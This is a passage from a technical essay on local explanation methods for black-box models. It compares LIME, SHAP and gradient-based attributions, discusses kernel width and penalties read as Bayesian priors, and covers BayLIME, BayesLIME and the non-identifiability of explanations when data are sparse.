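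The cubic model shows how much the eight methods can differ. At $x_0 = 0.5$, with 0 as the replacement value and no penalty, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients all return 0.125, the change in output when $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5. Gradient × Input returns 0.375 and Vanilla Gradients returns 0.75. SmoothGrad and C-LIME, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, return 1.5.

SmoothGrad matches gradients and C-LIME minimises squared error, but Han and colleagues prove that under Gaussian noise the two losses always lead to the same weights, given enough samples. For the cubic at $x_0 = 0$, both give a slope of $3\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With uniform noise on [−1, 1], squared error gave a slope of 0.6 and gradient matching gave 1. The neighbourhood can therefore determine whether changing the loss alters the explanation.

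Some well-known methods do not fit the framework. Han and colleagues exclude several, including Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, because their attributions can be independent of the model. Methods that report only the size of each gradient, without its sign, correspond to an invalid loss because their surrogates can never have a negative weight.

Other work has reached similar conclusions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) recovers several existing methods by changing only the measure that weights the inputs. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices, including the reference value and the distribution of altered inputs. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the function-approximation framework,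 including its requirement of a valid loss.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

If every method approximates the black-box model in some neighbourhood, an analyst might hope that one surrogate does well in all of them. Han and colleagues prove that this is impossible unless the surrogate class can reproduce the model. They first define the distance between the model and the class. In slightly simplified notation,

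$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \ell(f, g, x).$$

Each surrogate has a worst error over the input space $\mathcal{X}$, and $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is the smallest of these. By the theorem, any surrogate, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ on another neighbourhood.

The proof uses the input where the chosen surrogate's error is largest, and takes the straight line from the explained instance to that input as the new neighbourhood. The surrogate's largest error on this line is therefore its largest error on any input, which is at least as large as that of the best surrogate in the class.

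For the cubic on [−1, 1], with lines through 0 and absolute error as the loss, the distance is 0.25. A line with slope 0 is almost exact very close to 0 but misses by 1 at either end of the range.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The new neighbourhood may include inputs far from the explained instance that nobody has asked about. The theorem also concerns the worst error in a neighbourhood, not the average. A slope of 0.75 never misses the cubic by more than 0.25 on any neighbourhood within [−1, 1], so the theorem is no obstacle for an analyst who can tolerate that much error. The theorem does support the advice Han and colleagues draw from it, to specify the neighbourhood before asking for the best explanation.

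### Choosing a method by model recovery

Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing among methods. It applies when the black-box model belongs to the surrogate class, for example because both are linear. A method passes if, for some setting of its noise distribution, the best surrogate is the black-box model itself.

If a model multiplies feature A by 2, and A is 4 in a given instance, SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients and C-LIME return 2, the model's coefficient. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input fail because they return 8, the coefficient multiplied by the input. The rule therefore recommends the first three methods for continuous features. For binary features, gradients have no meaning, and the rule recommends LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. None of the eight methods passes for features with several discrete values, so an analyst would have to design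 a new one.

The values 2 and 8 differ largely in their units. An analyst who knows that A is 4 can divide 8 by 4 to get 2, although this fails when the feature's value is zero. Han and colleagues note that a small change to the loss would make the failing methods recover linear models. For Integrated Gradients, this change amounts to skipping the final multiplication by the input.

Their other counterexample is more serious. Suppose the model is $\sin(wx)$ and the explained instance is $x_0$. A method that either keeps $x_0$ or replaces it with 0 queries the model at only those two inputs. If $wx_0$ is an integer multiple of $\pi$, the output is zero at both. Infinitely many other values of $w$ give the same two outputs, and repeating the queries would never distinguish them, so $w$ is not identifiable from this kind of data.

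### What the experiments tested

Han and colleagues ran three experiments on two datasets. One has 2,938 records on life expectancy by country and year, with 20 features. The other has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and neural networks with three, five and eight hidden layers. They explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test inputs, using 1,000 perturbations for the methods that need them.

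The first experiment compared standard implementations of seven methods, all but C-LIME, with versions built from the framework. The explanations nearly matched when the framework version had the neighbourhood and loss that the theory assigns to the method. The second experiment tested whether the methods recovered the regression models. As predicted, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients returned the weights of the life-expectancy regression, while the other five returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. Results on the credit data were similar.

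The third experiment altered the features that an explanation ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved. If the explanation is good, the prediction should move little. The five methods that switch features off or shrink the input did best when features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when Gaussian noise was added. Each method therefore did best on the test that resembled its own neighbourhood, and Han and colleagues warn that the choice of perturbations directly determines which method comes out ahead. This makes such a test a poor way to choose between methods that use different neighbourhoods.

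The neural networks in these experiments may also have been easy cases. On the credit data they were 75% accurate, compared with 74% for logistic regression. On life expectancy their squared error was only about a sixth lower than the linear model's. The networks may have been close to linear where the data lay, although similar accuracy does not prove that two models compute similar functions.

### How far the recovery rule helps

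There is a good argument for the rule. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, ask why anyone should trust a method to explain a deep network if it fails on a linear model, where the right answer is known. Their own analysis shows that the check can catch real faults. By default, LIME's software for tables sorts each feature's values into four bins and uses membership of the instance's bin as the surrogate's input. For a linear model with a coefficient of $\lambda$ on some feature, they prove that the attribution approaches

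$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{p-1} \sum_{b=1}^{p} (\mu_{*} - \mu_b),$$

where $p$ is the number of bins, $\mu_b$ is the average value in bin $b$, and $\mu_{*}$ is the average in the instance's own bin.

Suppose the feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the instance lies slightly above 0. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the attribution is about $3.3\lambda$. With five bins, the instance falls in the middle one, the differences cancel, and the attribution is zero for any $\lambda$. In an experiment with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg brought every attribution close to zero by moving from four bins to five.

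However, an analyst cannot use the rule to choose among the losses in the cubic example. If the model were $f(x) = cx$, absolute error, squared error, worst-case error and gradient matching would all return $c$, so all four pass. They give different slopes for $x^3$ because it is not a line. Black-box models are rarely as simple as their surrogates, so the rule tests methods in a case that seldom arises. An analyst can infer little from a pass about how a method behaves when every surrogate is wrong.

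The rule also doesn't address sparse data. It concerns whether a method could recover the model from a suitable noise distribution, with as many perturbations as necessary. Even if the two-feature model were exactly linear, its coefficients could not be determined from the single instance at (2, 1). Han and colleagues recommend holding back some perturbations to check the surrogate, because a fit to a small number of them may not generalise, but an analyst with four nearby instances can hardly spare any.

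When a model applies different linear formulas to different groups, choosing the right neighbourhood can matter far more than choosing between squared and absolute error. For example, a lender might score salaried applicants on income and debt, and self-employed applicants on turnover and savings. *Regional Explanations* proves that Shapley values can still attribute part of a salaried applicant's score to turnover, even when all features are independent and the computation is exact. This happens because the calculation also replaces employment status, which brings in the formula for self-employed applicants. An ordinary linear fit to varied salaried applicants would recover the right formula.

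How much an explanation reveals about other inputs also depends on what the analyst can assume about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers an analyst who knows the exact gradient at the explained instance. If the model could be any polynomial, the gradient gives no information about how the model classifies other inputs, because for any finite set of other inputs and any choice of decisions on them, some polynomial has that gradient and produces those decisions. If the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly, the gradient rules out some possibilities. No loss function supplies this assumption, so the analyst has to justify it separately.

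### Kernel width as part of the loss

LIME multiplies each squared error by a kernel weight, so the kernel width determines which errors count. Changing the width therefore changes the loss, and can alter an explanation more than switching from squared to absolute error. In the cubic example, halving the range to [−0.5, 0.5] lowers the squared-error slope from 0.6 to 0.15. For $x^3 - 0.3x$, the same change flips the slope's sign, from 0.30 to −0.15. Both slopes are correct for their ranges, since the curve falls near 0 but rises overall across the wider range.

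Garreau and von Luxburg show that similar reversals occur in LIME. LIME's attributions approach zero as the width shrinks and settle at fixed values as the width grows, but some change sign in between, as one did for a model trained on wine data. The sign changes that *Regional Explanations* reported on German Credit came from halving the width from the median distance between records, a common rule of thumb for setting it.

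The kernel also interacts with the penalty. Instead of weighting distant instances less, an analyst can draw fewer of them and give each the same weight. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, prove that the two approaches have the same expected loss, apart from a constant factor. That factor matters once there is a penalty, as Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, point out. If $e$ is the squared error, $\pi$ the kernel weight, $Z$ its average and $\lambda R$ the penalty, then

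$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\pi e] + \lambda R = Z\left(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{P}}[e] + \frac{\lambda}{Z} R\right),$$

where $P$ is the original sampling distribution and $\tilde{P}$ is the one that draws close instances more often. Narrowing the kernel lowers $Z$, which has the same effect as strengthening the penalty.

LIME's default kernel width for images is 0.25. In Tan and colleagues' kernel formula, this gives an image with one superpixel greyed out a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. If the image has 20 superpixels, only about 2 samples in 100,000 grey out one or none. The average weight is about one millionth, so 1,000 samples have an expected total weight of about 0.001, while the penalty has a strength of 1. The penalty therefore shrinks every attribution almost to zero, and the small values that remain depend heavily on chance.

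Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs and an image-recognition network, repeating each explanation with ten random seeds. At the default width, with more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between two runs' top 20 superpixels was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two alternatives that build closeness into the sampling gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples. However, the formula for one of them leaves each superpixel unaltered with a probability of about 0.9999999 at this width, so 400 samples would almost always be 400 copies of the original photograph. If the experiment followed the formula, the runs may have agreed because they contained no information about the superpixels. The other alternative avoids this problem by adding Gaussian noise to the image.

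Gaudel and colleagues found the same collapse in a wine dataset. At a width of 0.1 every LIME attribution was zero, and raising the width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features. Their remedy, S-LIME, draws inputs from a continuous range around the instance, so a narrow neighbourhood still contains varied data. On COMPAS, they explained a logistic regression whose important features they knew. S-LIME found all of them, while LIME found 52% on average. S-LIME did no better than LIME on decision trees, whose outputs are constant almost everywhere, so a very small neighbourhood shows no effect of any feature.

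Analysts have little agreed guidance on kernel width. According to *OptiLIME* (2020), a wider kernel makes repeated explanations more consistent but worsens the fit. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths because attributions can vanish or change sign at some smaller widths, and they consider LIME's default for tabular data satisfactory. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that this default is too wide to count as local.

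Published accounts differ on the default kernel width. For a table with 20 features, Gaudel and colleagues give 0.75, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* gives a formula that yields about 3.4, and Garreau and von Luxburg give one that yields about 3.9, with a slightly different kernel. An instance with 5 of its 20 entries altered would have a weight of about 0.0001 under the first description, 0.64 under the second and 0.85 under the third. A study that reports only "default settings" may therefore leave its loss function unclear.

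One way to choose the width is to try several and keep the one with the best fit. Gaudel and colleagues found that the fit peaked at the widths where explanations best identified the features that mattered, which supports this method. The best width varied from 0.0001 to 0.02 across three predictions by one neural network. But the method needs plenty of data. With 50 queries and 61 numbers to estimate, an unpenalised surrogate can usually fit every query exactly at any width, so the fit can't be used to choose between widths.

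## Choosing by prior: from penalty to posterior

A penalty breaks the tie among the surrogates on the line $2a + b = 2$ by acting as a prior, even if the analyst doesn't think of it as one. We can derive the prior that corresponds to each penalty with a little algebra.

### Penalties as priors

Suppose that the surrogate's error on instance $i$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/(\alpha w_i)$. Here $w_i$ is the kernel weight, so the surrogate may miss distant instances by more, and $\alpha$ is the *noise precision*, which is high when the analyst expects small errors. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and reversing the sign gives

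$$-\log P(\beta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - x_i\beta)^2 - \log P(\beta) + \text{constant}.$$

The sum is LIME's weighted squared error. The most probable attributions, called the posterior *mode*, minimize the whole expression, so the term $-\log P(\beta)$ acts as a penalty.

Take a Gaussian prior under which the attributions are independent, each with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. Its negative logarithm is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2$ plus a constant. After multiplication by $2/\alpha$, the quantity to minimise is

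$$\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - x_i\beta)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\sum_j \beta_j^2,$$

which is ridge regression with a penalty of strength $\lambda/\alpha$. A Laplace prior has a density proportional to $e^{-|\beta_j|/s}$, with a sharp peak at zero and a width set by $s$. The same steps then give a penalty of $\frac{2}{\alpha s}\sum_j |\beta_j|$, which is the lasso.

LIME's limit of $K$ features is equivalent to an infinite penalty on surrogates with more than $K$ features, which corresponds to a prior that gives those surrogates zero probability. Leaving out the penalty, as KernelSHAP does, corresponds to a flat prior over surrogates.

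In the two-feature example, the single instance at (2, 1) has an output change of 2. A ridge penalty of strength $r$ gives $a = 4/(5+r)$ and $b = 2/(5+r)$. As $r$ shrinks towards zero, the answer approaches (0.8, 0.4). A lasso penalty of strength $r$, for any $r$ below 8, gives $a = 1 - r/8$ and $b = 0$, which approaches (1, 0). Even a vanishingly weak penalty therefore picks out a single point on the line. The size of each exact fit shows why the two penalties disagree:

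| Exact fit $(a, b)$ | Ridge: $a^2 + b^2$ | Lasso: $\lvert a\rvert + \lvert b\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| (0, 2) | 4.00 | 2.0 |
| (2, −2) | 8.00 | 4.0 |

Ridge penalizes squared attributions, so one large attribution is penalized more than two moderate ones, and ridge divides the effect between A and B. The lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values. Because the instance differs by 2 in A and by only 1 in B, an attribution of 1 on A explains as much as an attribution of 2 on B, so the lasso assigns the whole effect to A.

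### What the mode leaves out

The link between penalties and priors concerns only the peak, or mode, of the posterior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian statistics, explains that the best single number to report from a posterior depends on another loss function, which compares the reported number with the unknown true value. The mode is best if only an exact hit counts, the mean is best under squared error, and the median is best under absolute error. The mean, median and mode of a Gaussian posterior are equal, so ridge regression gives all three.

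Under a Laplace prior, the posterior mode, median and mean differ. Suppose $s = 1$ and the analyst treats the equation $2a + b = 2$ as exact. The mode is (1, 0), the median is about (0.76, 0.47) and the mean is about (0.71, 0.58). The probability that $b$ is greater than 1 is about a third, and the probability that it is exactly 0 is zero. Leaving feature B out of a lasso explanation therefore does not imply a belief that B is irrelevant, at least under the prior that corresponds to the lasso.

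A penalty also carries less information than a prior. The ridge estimate depends only on the ratio $\lambda/\alpha$, so $\lambda = \alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = \alpha = 100$ give the same attributions. But the posterior is ten times as wide in the first case as in the second, so an analyst who wants a credible interval has to choose both numbers.

### BayLIME: combining a prior centre with the data

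Ridge and lasso pull attributions towards zero. If the analyst has reason to expect some other value, a Gaussian prior can have its centre there instead. This is the main idea of BayLIME, the Bayesian version of LIME that Zhao and colleagues developed. They give the attributions a Gaussian prior with centre $\mu_0$ and, in the simplest case, the same variance $1/\lambda$ for each. With the likelihood above, twice the negative log posterior is

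$$\alpha\,(y - X\beta)^{\top}W(y - X\beta) + \lambda\,(\beta - \mu_0)^{\top}(\beta - \mu_0) + \text{constant}.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives a quadratic term, $\beta^{\top}(\lambda I + \alpha X^{\top}WX)\beta$, and a linear term, $-2\beta^{\top}(\lambda\mu_0 + \alpha X^{\top}Wy)$. Any density of this form is Gaussian. The matrix in the quadratic term is the inverse of its covariance $S_n$, and its mean $\mu_n$ follows from the linear term:

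$$S_n^{-1} = \lambda I + \alpha X^{\top}WX, \qquad \mu_n = S_n\left(\lambda\mu_0 + \alpha X^{\top}Wy\right).$$

When the nearby instances determine every attribution, they have an unpenalised estimate $\hat\beta$ of their own, and the posterior mean becomes

$$\mu_n = S_n\lambda\,\mu_0 + S_n\,\alpha X^{\top}WX\,\hat\beta.$$

The matrices multiplying $\mu_0$ and $\hat\beta$ sum to the identity, so the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior centre and the data estimate.

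The case of one feature is easier to follow. If every instance has the same kernel weight $w$, the mean is

$$\mu_n = \frac{\lambda\,\mu_0 + D\,\hat\beta}{\lambda + D}, \qquad D = \alpha w\sum_i x_i^2,$$

where $D$ measures how much the data are worth. Suppose the prior has its centre at 0.8 with a strength $\lambda$ of 20, while the data alone suggest 0.2. If the data are also worth 20, the posterior mean is halfway between the two, at 0.5. If they are worth 200, it is $(20 \times 0.8 + 200 \times 0.2)/220$, or about 0.25. The posterior variance is $1/(\lambda + D)$, so the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81 in the first case and from about 0.12 to 0.39 in the second. With $\alpha$ known, these widths do not depend on how far apart the prior and the data are. An analyst whose data had agreed with the prior at 0.8 would get intervals just as wide.

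Zhao and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as the number of data points behind the prior. This is literally true only when $\alpha$ and $w$ are both 1. For a standardised feature in a table, $\sum_i x_i^2$ is roughly the number of queries $n$, so $D$ is about $\alpha w n$. If the analyst expects errors of about 0.1, then $\alpha$ is 100, and a prior of strength 20 counts for only a fifth of a query made at full weight. A superpixel is switched on in about half of the altered images, so it contributes about $n/2$ to the sum, and each query about it counts half as much.

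With several features, the weights are matrices, and the average for a given feature may fall outside the range between the prior centre and the data estimate. In the earlier near-tie, the instances at (2, 1) and (4, 2.1), with output changes of 2 and 4.2, give a data estimate of (0, 2). With a prior centred on (0, 0) and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and the kernel weights set to 1, the posterior mean is about (0.79, 0.41). A's attribution is now 0.79, although it is zero in both the prior centre and the data estimate. This happens because the two instances constrain $2a + b$ well, so the posterior mean stays close to the line $2a + b = 2$, and the prior determines its position along that line.

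### How BayLIME sets unknown strengths

BayLIME has three options, which differ in how much the analyst has to supply:

| Option | Prior centre $\mu_0$ | Prior strength $\lambda$ | Noise precision $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-informative | zero | fitted | fitted |
| Partially informative | supplied | supplied | fitted |
| Fully informative | supplied | supplied | supplied |

To fit a strength, the software looks for the value with the highest *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all attributions that the prior allows:

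$$P(y \mid \lambda, \alpha) = \int P(y \mid \beta, \alpha)\,P(\beta \mid \lambda)\,d\beta.$$

In the two-feature example with a prior centred on zero, the output change at (2, 1) is $2a + b$ plus the error. Before the analyst observes it, this change has mean zero and variance $5/\lambda + 1/\alpha$. If the errors are negligible, a very weak prior with $\lambda = 0.05$ spreads the predictions so widely that the observed change of 2 has a density of only 0.04. A strong prior with $\lambda = 5$ concentrates them near zero and gives a density of 0.05. The best value is $\lambda = 1.25$, which gives the observed change its highest density, 0.12.

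However, if $\alpha$ is unknown too, one instance cannot determine both strengths. The marginal likelihood is highest whenever $5/\lambda + 1/\alpha = 4$, which many pairs satisfy. With $\lambda = 1.25$ and negligible error, the posterior mean is (0.8, 0.4). With $\lambda = \alpha = 1.5$, it is (0.67, 0.33). With $\alpha = 0.25$ and a prior so strong that it allows only zero, both attributions are zero and the whole output change is treated as error. BayLIME's fitting algorithm starts from initial values and iterates until they converge, so in a tie like this the starting values determine where it stops. More instances usually resolve the tie, but an analyst with very few should not assume that the data are enough to determine both strengths.

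The name "non-informative" is also misleading here. A prior centred on zero with equal variances gives A twice B's attribution whatever strengths the algorithm sets, and the data don't support that ratio over any other.

### BayesLIME: a prior that reproduces LIME

Slack and colleagues wanted to report how uncertain a LIME explanation is without changing the explanation. Their model, BayesLIME, treats the error variance $\sigma^2$ as unknown:

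$$y_i = x_i\beta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{w_i}\right), \qquad \beta \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Scaled-Inv-}\chi^2(n_0, \sigma_0^2).$$

The last distribution is a standard prior for a variance. Here $\sigma_0^2$ is a guess at the variance, and $n_0$ is the number of observations the guess counts as. BayesLIME sets both to one millionth.

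In BayLIME's terms, the noise precision and the prior strength are both $1/\sigma^2$, so their ratio is always 1. For any given $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is therefore

$$\hat\beta = (X^{\top}WX + I)^{-1}X^{\top}Wy.$$

This expression does not contain $\sigma^2$, so averaging over the unknown variance leaves it unchanged. It also equals the LIME estimate with a ridge penalty of strength 1, which Slack and colleagues use, but not the estimate without the penalty.

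The BayesLIME paper describes the tiny values of $n_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ as making the prior uninformative, but this is true only of the prior on the error variance. The prior on the attributions is still centred at zero with a fixed strength relative to the noise, which matters when data are few. From the single instance at (2, 1), BayesLIME gives attributions of (0.67, 0.33) and so predicts an output change of 1.67 instead of the observed 2.

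### Directions that the data never update

When two candidate explanations give the observed data the same probability, Bayes' rule keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the prior, as it did with income and debt after the first query in the loan example. For surrogates with continuous attributions, the same is true of explanations that differ only along the null space, the directions in which attributions can change without affecting the fit.

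Suppose the prior is Gaussian with independent attributions of equal variance $1/\lambda$, the strengths $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are fixed, and $v$ is a direction of length 1 in the null space, so that $Xv = 0$. Multiplying BayLIME's inverse covariance by $v$ gives

$$S_n^{-1}v = \lambda v + \alpha X^{\top}W(Xv) = \lambda v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S_n v = \frac{v}{\lambda}.$$

The posterior variance along $v$ is $v^{\top}S_n v = 1/\lambda$, exactly what it was under the prior. The mean along $v$ does not move either:

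$$v^{\top}\mu_n = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,v^{\top}\left(\lambda\mu_0 + \alpha X^{\top}Wy\right) = v^{\top}\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\,(Xv)^{\top}Wy = v^{\top}\mu_0.$$

For any direction $u$ orthogonal to $v$, the posterior covariance $u^{\top}S_n v$ is zero, so learning about $u$ from the data gives no information about $v$. These equations hold for any number of instances, any kernel weights and any outputs.

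With a single instance at (2, 1), $\lambda = \alpha = 1$ and a kernel weight of 1, the inverse covariance has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). Multiplying (2, 1) by this matrix gives (12, 6), which is six times the original vector, while multiplying (1, −2) leaves it unchanged. The variance therefore falls from 1 to 1/6 along (2, 1) and stays at 1 along (1, −2).

Someone who saw just the separate attributions could miss that the data measure only $2a + b$. The variance of $a$ falls from 1 to 1/3 and the variance of $b$ from 1 to 5/6 because each attribution contributes to that sum. Even with unlimited records at (2, 1), the variances of $a$ and $b$ would fall only to 1/5 and 4/5. The 95% interval for $b$ would still run from about −1.35 to 2.15, wide enough to include B lowering the output, having no effect, or accounting for the whole change.

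Near-ties behave almost the same way. Adding the instance at (4, 2.1) makes both attributions identifiable in principle, but the variance in the least certain direction falls only from 1 to 0.998. The analyst would need about 635 copies of the pair to halve that variance.

### When the null direction appears to move

The proof requires the attributions to be independent and have equal variances under the prior. Suppose the analyst is less sure about A and gives $a$ a prior variance of 4, keeping 1 for $b$. If the data then show that $2a + b$ is exactly 2, the posterior mean is about (0.94, 0.12). The expected value of $a - 2b$, which measures position along the null direction, moves from 0 to about 0.71, and its variance falls from 8 to about 5.9. The expected value moves because $a - 2b$ and $2a + b$ are correlated under this prior, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

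*The Bayesian Way* gives a definition, due to the statistician Philip Dawid, that covers this case. Split the unknowns into two parts, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The second part is non-identifiable if

$$P(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1, \text{data}) = P(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1),$$

so that anyone who already knew $\theta_1$ would learn nothing more about $\theta_2$ from the data. Here $\theta_1$ is $2a + b$ and $\theta_2$ is $a - 2b$. The definition allows the overall distribution of $\theta_2$ to change, as it does in the example, provided the change comes entirely through $\theta_1$.

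*How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, suggests treating identification as a matter of degree and measuring it by how far the posterior moves from the prior. This works well when the prior makes the directions the data measure independent of those they do not. Otherwise, the posterior may move far in an unmeasured direction only because the analyst's prior linked it to a measured one.

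BayesLIME has a link of this kind because it sets the prior variance of the attributions equal to the unknown error variance $\sigma^2$. Slack and colleagues argue that someone who expects a small error should also be more confident about the attributions. But suppose there are 100 records at (2, 1), each with an output change of 2 and a kernel weight of 1. A linear surrogate fits them almost perfectly, so BayesLIME infers a very small $\sigma^2$, which narrows the prior in every direction, including the null direction. The resulting 95% credible intervals are about 0.72 to 0.88 for $a$ and 0.24 to 0.56 for $b$. The surrogates (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2) fit all 100 records perfectly, but all three lie outside those intervals. With fixed strengths of 1, the interval for $a$ would have been about −0.08 to 1.68.

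Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of perturbations grows, BayesLIME's estimate converges to the right answer and its uncertainty disappears. Their proof assumes that each feature is switched on or off randomly and independently. With enough such samples, no null space remains, so the shrinking uncertainty is justified. An analyst who applies the same formulas to real records with perfectly correlated features has no such guarantee. BayLIME's non-informative option carries a similar risk because it fits one prior strength for all directions from data that may cover only some of them.

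### Why priors usually wash out, and why they may not here

A common defence of Bayesian methods is that the choice of prior stops mattering once there are enough data. Several theorems support this, and the best known is by the mathematician Joseph Doob, from 1949. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) gives a detailed version. Let nature draw an unknown $\theta$ from the prior, and let observations arrive independently from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid \theta)$. If

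$$p(\cdot \mid \theta) \neq p(\cdot \mid \theta') \quad \text{whenever} \quad \theta \neq \theta',$$

the posterior concentrates on the true $\theta$ as the observations accumulate. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the corollary that two people with different priors who see the same observations will come to agree.

The displayed condition is identifiability. Surrogates such as (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2) violate it because they tie on every record along (2, 1). The table shows the posterior means of two analysts who both set $\lambda = \alpha = 1$. One centres the prior on (0, 0), while the other expects only B to affect the output and centres it on (0, 2). The output change is 2 at (2, 1) and 1 at (0, 1), and every record has a kernel weight of 1.

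| Records seen | Prior centred on (0, 0) | Prior centred on (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at (2, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0, 2) |
| 1,000 at (2, 1) | (0.80, 0.40) | (0, 2) |
| 1 at (2, 1) and 1 at (0, 1) | (0.55, 0.64) | (0.18, 1.55) |
| 10 at each | (0.52, 0.93) | (0.43, 1.11) |
| 1,000 at each | (0.50, 1.00) | (0.50, 1.00) |

If all the records lie along one line, the analysts will never agree, even with a thousand records. A single record in a new direction brings their answers closer, and more records at both points lead them to the same answer.

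Another limitation of Doob's theorem is that its guarantee excludes a set of values of $\theta$ to which the prior gives zero probability. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) accepts the criticism that nobody can tell whether a particular value belongs to that set, but argues that the exceptions are negligible in many practical models, again assuming identifiability. A more obvious exception arises when an analyst is certain from the start that B has no effect and so will never learn otherwise.

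The theorem also assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right, which is seldom true of a linear surrogate for a complicated model. *The Bayesian Way* describes a version without that assumption, for a finite list of candidates. Under standard conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidate whose predicted distribution is closest to the true one, but only if a single candidate is closest. Surrogates that tie on every available record are equally close, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior.

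David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved another theorem in 1962 that does not require identifiability. As Parmigiani (2012) summarised it in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data. However, this agreement concerns predictions of future observations from the same source. The two analysts in the table come to agree about the next record along (2, 1), but they still disagree about A and B, and about what the black-box model would return at (0, 1), where the first expects a change of 0.4 and the second a change of 2.

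Statisticians must remove ties from a model before applying Doob's theorem. *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2022) does this for mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several groups. Swapping the groups' labels changes nothing observable, so the proof restricts the parameters to make them identifiable. This is harmless because the labels are arbitrary. Restricting the line $2a + b = 2$ to a single point would also restore identifiability, but the choice of point would determine the explanation.

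### Bayesian inference in non-identified models

Statisticians and econometricians have argued about unidentifiability for more than fifty years. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that it "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, explain in what sense this is correct. If the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is 1, the posterior is proper too, and the analyst can always calculate it. A flat prior over an unlimited range does not guarantee this. In the two-feature example, the posterior would be spread evenly along an infinite line, which is not a probability distribution.

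We can calculate a posterior even when the data have not shaped it. Joseph Kadane argued in the 1970s that identification is a property of the likelihood, and so is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, wrote that there is "no Bayesian free lunch": with a proper prior, a non-identified model can always be analyzed, but some quantities will have identical prior and posterior distributions. With the equal-variance prior, $a - 2b$ is one of them.

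San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, take a stricter view. They argue that a posterior for an unidentified quantity only ever reflects learning about the identified one, and that analysts should warn readers when they report it. In one of their examples, a medical test has unknown accuracy, and the share of patients who test positive depends on the test's sensitivity, its specificity and how common the disease is. The data determine only that share, which gives one equation for three unknowns, but a Bayesian program will still print estimates of all three. They also show that a prior can make an unidentified quantity identified only by ruling out some values completely, not by concentrating around a favoured value, however tightly. In the two-feature model, certainty that $b = 0$ would fix $a$ at 1, but a strong belief that $b$ is near zero would not identify $a$.

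Others think the distribution over the tied values can be useful. *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) describes the posterior with unlimited data, where the identified part is known exactly and everything else keeps its prior distribution given that part. In the two-feature example with $\lambda = 1$, this posterior is a bell curve along the line $2a + b = 2$, centred on (0.8, 0.4). The alternative is to report only the set of values that the data allow.

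Gustafson compared these approaches in a model of a clinical trial where some patients take or refuse the treatment regardless of which group they are assigned to. Nobody can observe how the refusers would have responded to it, so even unlimited data may show only that the average effect lies between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. When the true values were drawn from the prior, the posterior density at the true effect was typically about 12% higher than that of a uniform distribution over the interval. In a second model, of how genes and environment interact to cause disease, the gain was about 21%. Information in the data beyond the interval accounted for about 2 percentage points of the first gain and almost none of the second. Most of the benefit therefore came from the prior, which the comparison assumes is correct.

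If the prior is wrong, more data may not help. Gustafson (2012), in *On the behaviour of Bayesian credible intervals in partially identified models*, studied when the limiting credible interval misses the true value, starting from the intuition that this happens when the true value fits the prior poorly. The two-feature example behaves this way. With unlimited records at (2, 1), the 95% interval for $a$ settles at about −0.08 to 1.68, which contains the true value if the correct surrogate is (0.5, 1) but not if it is (2, −2).

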